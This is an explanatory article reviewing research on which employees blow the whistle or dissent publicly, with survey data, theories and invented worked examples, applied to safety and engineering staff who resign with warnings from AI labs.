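# Which employees blow the whistle or dissent in public: the research, and what it says about AI labs

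## What counts as speaking out, and whom theory expects to do it

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing in an organization by someone who works there or used to work there. Scholars of management, psychology and law have studied it systematically since about 1980. Most of their work compares employees who saw wrongdoing and reported it with those who saw it and kept quiet. *Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents* (Vadera, Aguilera and Caza, 2009), a review of the field, cites a 2005 survey in which 31 percent of US employees had witnessed misconduct by co-workers. Only 52 percent of those witnesses had reported it to an authority. Reports to a regulator, a court or a journalist are even rarer.

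Several researchers at AI labs have resigned with public warnings about the technology. These labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. People who follow the labs often say that the employees who speak out are mostly safety and policy staff, whose job is to study, measure, reduce or govern the risks of the company's AI systems. They say that infrastructure and product engineers, who build the computing and training systems or the products sold to users, rarely speak out. Testing that claim requires a clear definition of speaking out and some idea of who would be expected to do it in any workforce.

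### Whistleblowing, voice, silence and dissent

In *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), the management scholars Near and Miceli give the standard definition of whistleblowing. It occurs when current or former members of an organization disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to people or organizations that may be able to act. Whistleblowers may stay anonymous, and they lack the authority to stop the practice themselves, so a chief executive who cancels a fraudulent project is not a whistleblower. In this literature, an *observer* is an employee who has seen what they believe is wrongdoing, whether or not they report it.

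The most important word in that definition is "illegitimate", which Near and Miceli take from the sociologist Max Weber. An organization's act is legitimate when its members and society accept that the organization has the authority to do it. For example, some firms once required employees to buy the firm's products, and the practice lost its legitimacy when employees stopped accepting it. An employee who wants to change a practice that he merely dislikes, and that the firm has the right to continue, is engaged in another kind of dissidence.

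Scholars have disagreed about who has to hear a disclosure for it to count as whistleblowing. Some count only *external reporting*, to a regulator, court, journalist or the public. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, an open textbook chapter, quotes one such definition, which requires releasing non-public information outside the normal channels as a moral protest. Near and Miceli also include *internal reporting*, even to one's own supervisor, because nobody had yet shown that it was a different process. The choice of definition greatly affects the statistics. In one survey of US federal staff that Vadera and colleagues describe, more than 78 percent of the employees who reported something had gone to their immediate supervisor, so the typical whistleblower under the broad definition is someone the public never hears of.

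*Employee voice* means choosing to raise a concern, objection or suggestion at work, usually to a superior. Unlike whistleblowing, it doesn't require wrongdoing, so an engineer who asks for another week of testing is using it. *Employee silence* means withholding a concern, so an employee who has none isn't silent in this sense. Internal auditors and ombudsmen may have to report certain kinds of wrongdoing. Near and Miceli count this *role-prescribed reporting* as whistleblowing, but it fits badly under voice because it isn't voluntary.

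*Public dissent* is criticism of one's employer or former employer addressed to the public, whether or not it alleges wrongdoing. Kennedy (2012), in *Power and Dissent*, defines dissent in general as disagreement with a value, goal or practice that most of a group embraces. De Maria (2008), in *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, distinguishes whistleblowing from protest and notes that each can take place inside or outside the organization. In one of his cases, Susan Ray reported a fellow nurse at a Canadian hospital for dealing inappropriately with psychologically disturbed patients. When that brought no result, she took the matter to the professional regulator. Her first report was internal whistleblowing and her second was external, but neither was public dissent because neither was addressed to the public.

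Recent resignations at Anthropic fall outside Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing, or close to its edge. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's Safeguards Research Team, published a letter saying that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. In the long extracts in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns* (2026), he expresses pride in his work and says he plans to study poetry, but he does not allege any specific wrongdoing by Anthropic. The nearest he comes is a remark about constant pressure to set aside what matters most. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) presents the remark as being about the safety team, while Hindustan Times reads it as covering Sharma himself, the company and society at large. On either reading, it is hard to call the letter whistleblowing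 under that definition.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is harder to classify. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", referring to Anthropic and his earlier employer OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Other definitions that Near and Miceli review cover "irresponsibility", but under their own, the classification depends on whether racing to build a dangerous technology is an immoral practice or a business decision within the firm's authority. Coxon and his former employers would disagree about that. Two colleagues who stayed, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, then publicly agreed with parts of what he had said, so public dissent does not require resignation either.

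A study of whistleblowers and a list of public critics will pick up different people from the same company. Much of the academic research concerns internal reports of fairly definite wrongdoing, while most of the AI cases are public warnings about risk. The research can inform expectations about the AI cases, but only imperfectly.

### From a workforce to its public speakers

The few employees whom the public can name for speaking out have passed through five stages. They saw a problem, judged it serious, raised it inside the company, took it outside, and attached their names.

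According to Near and Miceli, an observer first decides whether an activity is wrong and whether to report it. The organization then decides whether to stop the activity and whether to punish the person who reported it. The cycle can then start again with a new audience. In their account, people go outside the organization when an internal complaint has failed, or when they fear the consequences of complaining internally, expect it to achieve less, or don't know the procedure. Some people may therefore skip complaining internally. An internal complaint can also end the matter, since a company that fixes the problems its employees raise gives them little reason to go further. A team may therefore have no public critics because its members are afraid, because they are content, or because they are good at getting their manager to listen.

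Each stage depends on different things. What a person sees depends mostly on their job. Near and Miceli gave this as one reason why most whistleblowers in the early case histories were men, who held a wider range of jobs and so had more chances to come across wrongdoing. Judgment depends on a person's values and on the evidence. Miceli and Near surveyed nearly 8,600 employees for *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (1985) and found more reporting where the evidence was convincing and the wrong was serious. To raise the matter internally, a person needs to know of a channel and have some trust in it. Going outside exposes them to *retaliation*, punishment for speaking that ranges from exclusion by colleagues to dismissal and legal action. The last stage is easy to forget. A researcher who briefs a journalist anonymously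 has spoken out but won't appear on any list of people who did.

A group can be over-represented among the speakers because of any one of these stages, and the final list of speakers does not show which. The *representation ratio* is a group's share of the speakers divided by its share of the workforce. A ratio above 1 means the group is over-represented.

The example below uses an invented lab with 4,000 employees, 400 of them safety staff. All the probabilities are also invented, and "goes public" combines the last three stages.

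| | Safety staff | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 400 | 3,600 |
| Chance of seeing a problem | 0.5 (200 people) | 0.1 (360 people) |
| Chance of then judging it serious | 0.6 (120 people) | 0.5 (180 people) |
| Chance of then going public | 0.1 (12 people) | 0.05 (9 people) |

Safety staff make up 10 percent of this workforce and 12 of the 21 people who spoke out, or 57 percent. Their representation ratio is 57 divided by 10, about 5.7. For everyone else, the ratio is 43 divided by 90, a little under 0.5.

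The difference per head is larger. Three percent of safety staff spoke out, compared with 0.25 percent of the others, a 12-fold gap. This gap is the product of the differences at each stage, 5 × 1.2 × 2. The factor of 5 comes from exposure alone, since safety staff were five times as likely to see anything. The factor of 2 comes from willingness to go public, which is what most people mean when they call one group braver than another. If safety staff had been no more exposed than their colleagues, an average of 2.4 of them would have spoken out instead of 12, and their ratio would have been about 2.1.

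A survey that questioned only employees who had seen a problem would find that 6 percent of this lab's safety staff (12 of 200) and 2.5 percent of its other staff (9 of 360) went public, a ratio of 2.4. That ratio is correct, and so is the ratio of 12, which is larger because safety staff are more likely to see a problem. Most whistleblowing surveys question only people who have seen a problem, so they provide little information about this difference in exposure.

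The ratio also depends on the size of the group. If a group makes up a share $s$ of the workforce and its members are $r$ times as likely as the others to speak, then

$$\text{representation ratio} = \frac{r}{1 + s(r-1)}$$

With $r = 12$ and $s = 0.1$, this gives the 5.7 above. If safety staff were 1 percent of the lab, the same 12-fold gap would give a ratio of 10.8, and at 30 percent it would give 2.8. Ratios from two companies where safety teams make up very different shares of staff are therefore comparable only after conversion back to rates per head.

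Classification also matters when the numbers are this small. If three of the twelve safety speakers belonged with the others, the ratio would fall from 5.7 to about 4.3. Coxon, for example, could easily be misclassified. Nolan calls him an engineer in one sentence and a researcher in another, and he researched how to train AI models. He wasn't on a safety team in any obvious sense, but his job wasn't maintaining servers either.

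### Why some people should speak more than others

The best-known theory of discontent in organizations comes from a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman. He argued that members of a declining organization can leave it (*exit*) or complain (*voice*), and that *loyalty* keeps them from leaving at once, which gives them a chance to complain. His "voice" is broader than employee voice and includes that of customers, shareholders and demonstrators. He originally treated exit as easy and voice as a burden. Hirschman (1974), in a sequel also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, revised his view of voice because the protests after the US invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings had reminded him that people sometimes seek it out as an end in itself.

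Hirschman's explanation is that working for a public good is the closest available substitute for having it. Nobody can tell how much protest it will take to change a policy, but people who feel strongly can at least be certain that they took part. This should happen where the public interest is at stake. Customers switch brands when a food product starts to taste worse, but they protest when it becomes a health hazard. Hirschman's own examples are consumers and shareholders. Applied to employees, his argument predicts that people who think their firm endangers the public will speak out, while those who think it is badly run will quietly leave.

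A public resignation letter doesn't fit neatly into this scheme because the employee leaves (exit) and speaks out (voice) at the same time. The threat of leaving can give an employee's objections more weight inside the firm. He loses that leverage when he resigns, but the firm can no longer fire him.

A second line of thought treats the observer as someone weighing an expected effect against an expected cost. Near and Miceli borrow it from expectancy theory, a theory of work motivation in which the urge to act depends on how likely each outcome seems and how much the person wants or dreads it. In a stripped-down form, an observer speaks if

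$$pB > qC$$

where $p$ is the perceived chance that speaking will stop the wrong, $B$ is how much the observer cares about stopping it, $q$ is the perceived chance of retaliation and $C$ is the harm that retaliation would do. The inequality treats the two sides as interchangeable, and Near and Miceli doubted that they are. They suggest that some chance of success may be a precondition, so that an observer who expects no effect never gets as far as thinking about retaliation. In the federal survey on which they drew, about 80 percent of respondents named effectiveness among their two most important motives and about 40 percent named protection from retaliation. If this is right, legal protection alone will do little for people who believe that nobody would listen.

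Near and Miceli then argue that power determines these quantities. Following the sociologist Richard Emerson, they define power as the reverse of dependence. An employee depends on the employer for money and standing, but less so if she has good *outside options*, meaning the jobs, savings and other support she could fall back on after leaving or being dismissed. Support from a spouse makes her less dependent, as does belonging to a profession whose norms favor speaking. High unemployment in her field should make her less likely to speak out. The employer also depends on her. If she is critical to operations and hard to replace, the firm has less freedom to punish her, and she may have more credibility when she complains.

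This theory gives no reason to expect safety staff to speak out more than other employees. If only power mattered, an engineer who keeps a training cluster running and whom competitors would readily hire should speak at least as freely as a policy analyst. If such engineers really are rarely heard from, something other than power must explain it.

Job duty may help explain who speaks out. Employees whose job includes reporting problems know that the matter is their business and where to report it, and keeping quiet would be a failure at work. Vadera and colleagues list a sense of role responsibility among the few individual traits that studies tie fairly consistently to whistleblowing. Duty protects people from retaliation less than one might expect. Near and Miceli mention a US Defense Department auditor who reported overcharging for aircraft parts and said he was then transferred against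 his will. The duty is also usually to report internally. A safety researcher's job is to tell the company about a risk, and hardly any job description includes telling the newspapers. A duty to report should therefore predict many internal reports, but public ones mainly where internal reports have failed.

Other theories start from conscience. The psychologist Linda Skitka did much to establish the study of *moral conviction*, an attitude held as a matter of right and wrong rather than preference or convention. In work that Vadera and colleagues summarize, Skitka and her colleague Elizabeth Mullen showed that people act on their most cherished moral values when those values are threatened. In 1986, the management scholar Jill Graham named protest by employees who object to a policy on grounds of conscience *principled organizational dissent*. *Organizational Dissent*, a textbook chapter,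 explains a similar distinction by the communication researcher Jeffrey Kassing between personal-advantage dissent, about matters such as unpopular shifts or low pay, and principled dissent, about unethical conduct.

In the inequality, conviction can raise $B$, the value of stopping the wrong. It can also add a term that does not depend on success, because the person would find silence intolerable even if speaking achieved nothing. The same term applies to Hirschman's protesters. Someone with this motive may speak even when $p$ is close to zero, which contradicts Near and Miceli's suggestion that hope of an effect comes first. Conviction is also hard to separate from role. People who worry about AI risk presumably apply for AI safety jobs more often than people who don't, so a safety team's readiness to speak could come from the work or from the kind of people who apply.

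Experiments by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané in the late 1960s found that people were slower to help in an emergency when they believed others were also witnessing it. The usual explanation is *diffusion of responsibility*, meaning that each bystander feels less obliged to help because the obligation seems to be shared. Hirschman made a similar prediction based on self-interest. He wrote that people who seem apathetic often do care but expect someone else to make the effort.

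Game theorists have a small model of this, the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that $n$ employees know of a problem, that each of them gains $b$ if anybody reports it, and that a reporter pays a cost $c$ smaller than $b$. If all of them reason alike, each is indifferent between reporting and waiting when the chance that all the others stay silent equals $c/b$, so each reports with probability

$$1 - (c/b)^{1/(n-1)}$$

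Extra witnesses make a report less likely. If a witness who reports loses half as much as they gain from a report being made, each of two witnesses reports half the time, and the chance that nobody reports is 25 percent. With ten witnesses, each reports about 7 percent of the time, and that chance rises to 46 percent.

Diffusion of responsibility should be strongest when a whole company shares a worry. It may also depend on how the company assigns responsibilities. A safety team reduces diffusion among its own members, who have been told that the problem is theirs, but it lets every other engineer leave the problem to them. This would make safety staff more likely to speak out and everyone else less likely to, even if both groups were equally brave and concerned.

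The table shows what each theory implies for the five characteristics that researchers have measured most often or that matter most at the labs. Several cells are inferences from a theory's mechanism, not predictions the theorists made.

| Theory | Role | Seniority | Tenure | Moral conviction | Outside options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit, voice and loyalty | More voice from those whose work touches public danger | No clear prediction | Where it builds loyalty, voice before exit | Turns voice from a cost into a benefit | Easier exit; a stronger threat for those who stay |
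| Expected effect against cost | More from those with good evidence and a known channel | Better chance of being heard, larger loss | Better knowledge of channels, more to lose | Raises the value of stopping the wrong | More speaking, since dismissal hurts less |
| Power and dependence | More from staff who are hard to replace, whatever they work on | Pulls both ways | Newcomers outside, veterans inside | Secondary | More speaking |
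| Role-prescribed duty | Much more from auditors, inspectors and safety staff, inside first | More where rank carries a duty to report | No clear prediction | Not needed | Secondary |
| Moral conviction and principled dissent | More wherever the work threatens a value the person holds | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Much more, even without hope of effect | Matter less |
| Diffusion of responsibility | More from sole witnesses and those assigned the problem | More, if fewer peers share the knowledge | No clear prediction | Weakens the effect | No clear prediction |

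Power theory has produced conflicting predictions about seniority. Near and Miceli expected whistleblowers to be younger and less experienced than other employees, because older staff would risk losing the years they have invested in the firm. They made an exception for ambitious juniors on a fast track, whose prospects depend on their superiors. Later researchers also started from power but predicted the reverse, because age and rank bring influence and so give senior people less to fear. Seniority raises $p$ and lowers $q$, which favors speaking, but it also raises $C$, which discourages it. The theory doesn't establish which effect is stronger, and Vadera and colleagues found that studies of age had mixed results. Executives at the very top are a separate case, because someone with the authority to stop a practice has no need to blow the whistle on it.

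Employees may also become more concerned as they gain seniority without becoming more likely to speak out. Nolan reports that Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote in his response to Coxon that at AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is one insider's impression. If it is right, senior staff judge the problem serious more often than junior staff do, and any shortage of them among those who speak publicly would have to arise at a later stage.

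The role of tenure is clearer when internal and external dissent are considered separately. Newcomers know the internal channels less well, identify less with the firm and have little standing with colleagues, so they have more reason to go outside, while veterans have the standing to complain internally. A list of public critics could therefore skew toward newcomers even in a company where veterans raise most of the concerns.

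Employees who report wrongdoing outside their organization often start out loyal to it. Most corporate whistleblowers in the case studies that Near and Miceli cite considered themselves very loyal. They told their superiors first and went outside only after being rebuffed and punished. A survey that measures loyalty after the event will find disaffected people, and researchers may mistake that disaffection for the cause of the report.

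Outside options create the other conflict, because they reduce what an employee loses by speaking out and also what she loses by leaving quietly. In another invented example, an employee's conscience would trouble her if she stayed in her job and said nothing, a loss of 3 units, but not if she left or spoke out. Losing the job would be a loss of 10. Speaking out has an expected benefit of 1 and a 50% chance of retaliation, which would lose her the job and a further 2 units through legal trouble and a damaged reputation. The expected value is 1 − 6 = −5 for speaking out, −10 for leaving, and −3 for silence, so she stays and says nothing.

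Now suppose a competitor makes her an offer, so that losing her job is a loss of only 2. Speaking is then worth 1 − 2 = −1 and leaving quietly is worth −2, so she speaks. If the further harm were 6 instead of 2, because a lawsuit or a bad reputation would follow her to the next employer, speaking would be worth 1 − 4 = −3, and she would take the new job and keep quiet. A good job market leads her to leave in both cases, but whether she speaks out depends on the penalties that a new job does not cancel.

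## Surveys of employees who saw wrongdoing

Most of what researchers know about who reports wrongdoing comes from surveys of large workforces that compare employees who saw wrongdoing and reported it with those who saw it but kept quiet. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects fair treatment in the federal civil service, has run several of these surveys, and academics have reanalyzed them for four decades.

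In the 2010 round, the Board invited 71,970 federal employees and 42,020 responded. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) sorted respondents by whether they had personally seen illegal or wasteful activity involving their agency in the past year, and by whom they had told.

| | Employees | Share of observers |
|---|---|---|
| Saw nothing | 34,463 | |
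| Saw something | 3,770 | 100% |
| – did not report it | 1,312 | 35% |
| – told only family, friends, co-workers or an unspecified "other" | 601 | 16% |
| – did not say whom they told | 93 | 2% |
| – reported it internally only | 1,405 | 37% |
| – reported it externally, with or without an internal report | 359 | 10% |

About 10 percent of the employees who answered had seen wrongdoing, and fewer than 1 percent of all who answered had reported it externally. Even that figure overstates how many spoke in public, because it includes people who went to the police, a federal watchdog, a union representative, Congress or an advocacy group, as well as those who went to the news media. Of the 359 employees who reported externally, 272 had also reported internally. This fits Near and Miceli's account, in which external whistleblowers usually try their superiors first, although the Board did not ask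 which report came first.

The reporting rate depends on how to count the 601 people who told only a friend, a colleague or somebody unspecified. Dungan and colleagues left them out, which gives a rate of 57 percent (1,764 of 3,076). If they count as people who didn't report, the rate falls to 48 percent.

Sixty percent of the observers had seen waste, such as a badly managed program or payments to ineligible people. Another 14 percent had seen bribery, favoritism in contracting or abuse of office, and 4 percent had seen theft. Only 4 percent, roughly 150 people, described a practice that endangered public health or safety, the category closest to what AI researchers have warned about. Nearly all of the wrongdoing (98.75 percent) had occurred in the observer's own work group, so what employees see depends on where they work.

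A larger sample can't fix some weaknesses of this design. Nobody checks whether the wrongdoing happened or whether the employee reported it. Employees also report both the supposed cause and the effect at the same time, after the event. Suppose an employee reports his manager, loses his good assignments, and then tells the Board that his agency treats people unfairly. In the data, he looks like someone who reported because the agency was unfair. Dungan and colleagues also note that people may describe their values in a way that justifies what they did or failed to do.

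The Board also surveys only current employees, so it misses anyone who resigned in protest or lost their job for speaking. Many of the AI labs' public critics come from that group.

### Rank and the duty to report

The early federal surveys described whistleblowers favorably, and Vadera and colleagues summarize several of them. In the Board's 1980 data, Miceli and Near found that observers who reported wrongdoing had better job performance, more education, higher pay and higher positions than those who stayed silent. *Individual and Situational Correlates of Whistle-Blowing* (Miceli and Near, 1988) studied observers in 22 organizations and linked reporting to professional status. Brewer and Selden, using the 1992 survey, also found that whistleblowers were high performers, who described high commitment, job satisfaction and job security and said that they cared about the public interest.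 These findings do not fit critics' description of whistleblowers as disgruntled employees.

Vadera and colleagues therefore list position, pay, performance and education among the fairly consistent predictors. But they also cite five studies that found no link between reporting and performance, education or position, including one by Miceli and Near themselves.

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) is the main meta-analysis of this evidence. It combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, with 18,781 people in total, and separated studies of actual reporting from studies that asked people what they would do. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to intentions than to actions. Studies of intentions are therefore likely to exaggerate how well anyone can predict which employees will blow the whistle.

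Their findings on individual traits are patchier than later citations suggest. Longer-serving employees and women were more likely to have actually reported. Older people were more likely to say they would report, but the pair had no data on age and actual reporting. In a passage that *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes, they explain the pattern by the commitment and power that come with age, tenure and rank. For age, that explanation rests only on what people said they would do. Oelrich (2021) also points out in *Intention without action?* that the intention and action results came from different studies with different designs. Some of the contrast between them may therefore reflect the studies rather than the respondents.

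Researchers usually measure the effect of rank with an *odds ratio*, the factor by which the odds of reporting are multiplied when a predictor rises by one unit. The odds are the number of observers who reported divided by the number who didn't, which in the 2010 federal data is 1,764 / 1,312, or 1.34. Dungan and colleagues found an odds ratio of about 1.09 for each step in supervisory rank, from non-supervisor to executive. For an average observer, one step up would raise the chance of reporting from 57 percent to 59 percent. Years of federal service and education made no detectable difference, and adding rank, years of service and education together did not significantly improve the model.

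Oelrich looked for the same effect in the private sector and didn't find it. In 2017, he surveyed 1,416 employees of companies with at least 100 staff in China, Germany and Russia. Almost a fifth had suspected a serious economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current employer. Among the 215 whose real decisions he could analyze, neither rank, tenure, age nor gender predicted who had reported. His conclusion that power and status may not be decisive is fair, but his data could not have detected an effect as small as the American one. His estimate for rank corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.19, with a margin of error from roughly 0.9 to 1.6. He also measured rank on a different scale. Both studies suggest that higher rank makes reporting only slightly more likely, if at all.

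Job duty is a better-supported predictor of reporting. Vadera and colleagues describe a 2002 study in which Miceli and Near used three sources: the Board's 1980 survey, questionnaires mailed out by the research foundation of the Institute of Internal Auditors, and answers from 1,952 women in the federal executive branch who had experienced sexual harassment. Observers who saw reporting as part of their role were more likely to report and more likely to believe that it had worked. Treviño and her colleagues found that people who saw reporting a peer as part of their role were both more inclined to do it and more likely to have done it.

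The rest of the evidence that Vadera and colleagues place under this heading concerns other people's expectations rather than job duties. Studies of Israeli soldiers and of 296 South Korean police officers showed more reporting, internal and external, by people who believed that those close to them would expect it. An engineer whose friends all think she should speak up is under that kind of pressure even if she has no duty to report.

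The effect of rank is also hard to separate from the effect of job duties. Managers hear about problems from their staff, and passing them on is part of the job. If a survey counts this as whistleblowing, managers will report more than other employees even if they are no braver and no better protected. This could explain part of the small rank effect in the federal surveys.

*Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (Brown, 2008), an edited collection, draws on the largest Australian study, a survey of 7,663 officials in 118 agencies. The survey listed 38 kinds of wrongdoing, and the analysis of whistleblowing excluded purely personal grievances, such as bullying or an unfair promotion decision. The study also distinguished *role reporters* from everyone else. These were people who learned of the wrongdoing only because someone reported it to them in their official capacity, or managers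 whose reports concerned only people lower in the hierarchy.

The Australian definition of "non-role" reporting excludes managers who were only passing on what others had reported to them, but any figure that uses it will still include people who were doing their jobs. An auditor with no staff who finds fraud by going through the accounts herself counts as a non-role reporter, because nobody reported it to her. A safety researcher who discovered a dangerous capability in her own tests would also count as one.

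Cassematis and Wortley, who both worked on that project, later looked for differences between Australian public employees who had reported wrongdoing and those who had seen it and stayed silent. Oelrich cites their 2013 study as finding that age, gender and tenure in the public sector made no difference. The seriousness of the wrongdoing mattered a good deal, as did whether the observer had personally suffered from it. The two groups were much alike on most other measures. The role of personal harm suggests that whistleblowers are not always disinterested defenders of the public, although people harmed by a practice often also have the best evidence of it.

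### Tenure, and why the studies disagree

There is little evidence that newcomers tend to report wrongdoing externally or that veterans tend to complain to their managers, though Vadera and colleagues accept both claims after reviewing the studies. If this pattern holds, the difference between internal and external reporting should matter most when studying tenure.

The link between short tenure and external reporting comes mainly from Dworkin and Baucus, who examined 63 legal cases about wrongful dismissal. Everyone in those cases had lost a job and gone to court. Employers may find it easier to dismiss a recent hire who goes to a regulator than a 20-year veteran, in which case newcomers would be overrepresented in such cases even if they were no more likely to report externally. The link between long tenure and internal reporting comes from Miceli and Near's 1988 study, in which most of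 the reports were internal. Vadera and colleagues cite five other studies that found no relationship with tenure. One of these, *Predictors of external whistleblowing* (1998), by Sims and Keenan, found that tenure, age and education did not predict external reporting. Its respondents were 248 adult business students, so it is weak evidence about who reports externally in practice.

Some of the disagreement comes from studies that use one word for several kinds of behavior. Among the studies of age that Vadera and colleagues review, one found that older workers were more likely to file discrimination claims, and another found that older employees in China did less internal reporting. A claim for one's own compensation and a report about someone else's fraud probably have different causes, so there is no reason to expect age to affect them in the same way.

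The predictors also overlap, since people who have been at a company for a long time tend to be older and to hold higher positions. Some researchers combine age, tenure and rank into one score and others include only one of them, so they can attribute the same effect to rank in one study and to tenure in another. Oelrich suggests this as a reason for the contradictions.

Sample size probably explains much of the remaining disagreement among studies. Suppose that 60 percent of senior observers report what they see and 50 percent of junior ones do, a difference large enough to matter to a company. A survey of 100 senior and 100 junior observers would find a statistically significant difference only about 30 percent of the time, so if ten teams ran it, about seven would report that seniority has no effect. With 1,500 observers in each group, nearly every team would find the difference. Most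 reviews list which studies found an effect and which didn't. Such a list can look contradictory even when every study has measured the same thing.

Vadera and colleagues offer another explanation. They argue that age and tenure are too remote from the decision to predict it reliably, and that it depends instead on how people see themselves, for example whether being moral is central to their identity. This is plausible, but they proposed it for future research and did not test it.

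### Occupation

Researchers have studied occupation much less than rank. The most relevant study, *Whistle-blowing in the Australian Public Service* (Fieger and Rice, 2018), used about 100,000 responses from the service's 2014 staff census. Several occupational and professional groups were at risk of low reporting, and employees from non-English-speaking backgrounds also reported less often. Fieger and Rice relate their results to the idea that organizational outsiders report less than people who feel sure of their cultural or organizational status.

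Reporting rates in the census differed between occupations even though everyone worked for the same national government, which makes it more plausible that infrastructure engineers and safety researchers at one company could behave differently. But a payroll officer and a park ranger come across different kinds of wrongdoing, with different evidence and different people to report it to. People in an occupation with a low reporting rate may be timid, or they may mostly see minor or ambiguous problems. With 100,000 responses, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

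If outsider status is the explanation, safety staff would report more at labs that treat their work as central, and less at labs that treat them as a marginal group with odd concerns. The gap in reporting between safety staff and engineers could then vary by lab.

Fieger and Rice also found that people in smaller organizations were less likely to report. Diffusion of responsibility would suggest the opposite, since an observer in a small organization has fewer people to leave the reporting to. Perhaps people in small agencies report less because it's harder to stay anonymous, or because they have to keep working with the person they reported. An organization's size is also only a rough guide to how many people in it know about a particular problem.

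### Moral concern and loyalty

Vadera and colleagues list personal morality among the inconsistent predictors. This is unsurprising, since researchers have measured different things under that name. Some tested how people reason about moral dilemmas. Dungan and colleagues cite two studies in which better moral reasoners were more likely to say they would report, and a field experiment by Miceli, Dozier and Near in which they were less likely to actually do so. Others asked whether people approve of whistleblowing, and found that those who do are more willing to try it. Keenan asked managers for their moral view of frauds. Among managers at all levels, those with stronger views were more likely to report minor fraud, but among middle managers alone, they were less likely to. None of these studies measured moral conviction in Skitka's sense, which concerns a person's attitude to one particular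 issue.

Dungan and colleagues took a different approach. Their theory is that whistleblowing sets two moral values against each other: fairness to people in general and loyalty to one's own group. In an earlier experiment they had found that people who valued fairness more highly relative to loyalty were more willing to report. The 2010 federal survey had no direct measure of fairness as a personal value, so they used the nearest thing available. From 147 candidate questions they built 14 scales, two of which concern moral values:

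- *Concern for others* averages five answers, including agreement that making a difference in society means more than personal achievement, and that the respondent would "go to bat for the rights of others" even at the risk of ridicule.
- *Loyalty* averages five worries that would affect a decision to report, such as harming the agency's reputation, damaging relations with co-workers and seeming disloyal.

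They then entered all 14 scales into one model to see what each predicted with the others held constant. The table gives the results for the scales that matter most here. The first column compares observers who reported with those who didn't. The second compares people who reported through internal channels with those who reported outside the organization. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

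| Scale | Odds ratio for reporting at all | Odds ratio for staying internal |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | 1.32* | 0.88 |
| Loyalty | 0.88* | 1.05 |
| Fairness of the organization | 1.13* | 1.17* |
| Education about whistleblowing by the employer | 1.00 | 1.12* |
| Understanding of what the watchdog agencies do | 1.16* | 0.89 |
| Doubts about the evidence or its seriousness | 0.83* | 1.01 |
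| Importance of anonymity and protection | 0.85* | 1.07 |
| Fear of reprisal | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Concern for others was the strongest predictor of reporting. One extra point on its five-point scale would raise an average observer's chance of reporting from 57 to 64 percent. One extra point of loyalty, on a four-point scale, would lower it from 57 to 54 percent. Both shifts are modest but larger than the effect of a step in rank. When the researchers accounted for how often the wrongdoing occurred and how much it cost, the result for concern held, but the result for loyalty weakened until it was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

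The measure of concern is partly circular. Someone who has just reported her supervisor is likely to agree that she would stand up for others even at the risk of ridicule, because she has done it. The researchers acknowledge that another of the five items, which asks about willingness to make "enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency", sounds more like loyalty than concern.

They ran a second study partly to deal with people justifying themselves afterwards. They asked 150 employed people, recruited online, about their values and workplaces, and only then mentioned whistleblowing and asked how likely they would be to report wrongdoing. Of the 14 measures, only concern for others and loyalty predicted the answers. This design removes the self-justification but replaces a real decision with an imagined one. When asked what would influence a colleague, the same people ranked the two values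 only ninth and eleventh. They put protection from reprisal, fear of reprisal and the fairness of the company at the top.

The strangest result in the table is for fear of reprisal, which has an odds ratio of 1.00, meaning no effect. Anyone who has worked in an office would naturally hesitate to take this at face value, and there is also a statistical reason for caution.

People who worry about upsetting their colleagues also tend to worry about punishment, so answers on the loyalty and fear scales were closely correlated, at 0.67. When a model includes two such scales, an effect that belongs to both can appear to belong to only one.

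Oelrich did find that fear affected real decisions. Each extra point on his five-point scale cut the odds of reporting by about a third. But the scale covers fear that reporting would be useless as well as fear of punishment, since one of its three questions is about whether respondents feared that nobody would investigate the case thoroughly. The two studies leave it unclear how much retaliation deters people after accounting for their loyalty and their expectation of success.

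In Oelrich's data, whether employees reported wrongdoing depended more on the workplace than on anything about the person. He counted five compliance measures: a compliance officer, a code of conduct, training, and two kinds of likely sanction for misconduct. With each additional measure an employee knew about, the odds that the employee had reported roughly doubled. Some people may have learned that the company had a compliance officer only when they looked for somewhere to report, which would inflate the figure. The direction still agrees with other research, such as *The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer and colleagues, 2024), which lists severe wrongdoing, financial incentives and a supportive climate among the conditions that increase reporting.

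### Inside or outside

Only two of the 14 scales significantly predicted which channel federal whistleblowers chose, and both describe the employer. Whistleblowers who thought their organization was fair were more likely to report internally, as were those whose employer had taught them about their rights and how to report. Neither moral scale was a significant predictor.

This makes sense if people decide whether to act based on their conscience, but choose where to report based on their workplace. Employees who believe their agency will handle a complaint properly have little reason to take it to Congress, and those who don't know the agency has an inspector general may never consider going there. *What Makes You a Whistleblower?* (Latan, Chiappetta Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) cites similar earlier work, in which observers tended to choose external or anonymous channels when their organization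 protected them poorly.

The data don't show that moral concern is irrelevant to the choice of channel, even though only organizational factors significantly predicted it. There were just 359 external reporters, so the estimates are imprecise. People with more concern for others were somewhat more likely to report externally. The estimate for concern is nearly as large as the one for organizational fairness, but it was not statistically significant (p = .18), while fairness just was (p = .043). The margin of error for concern is wide enough to include an effect on reporting externally as large as concern's effect on reporting at all.

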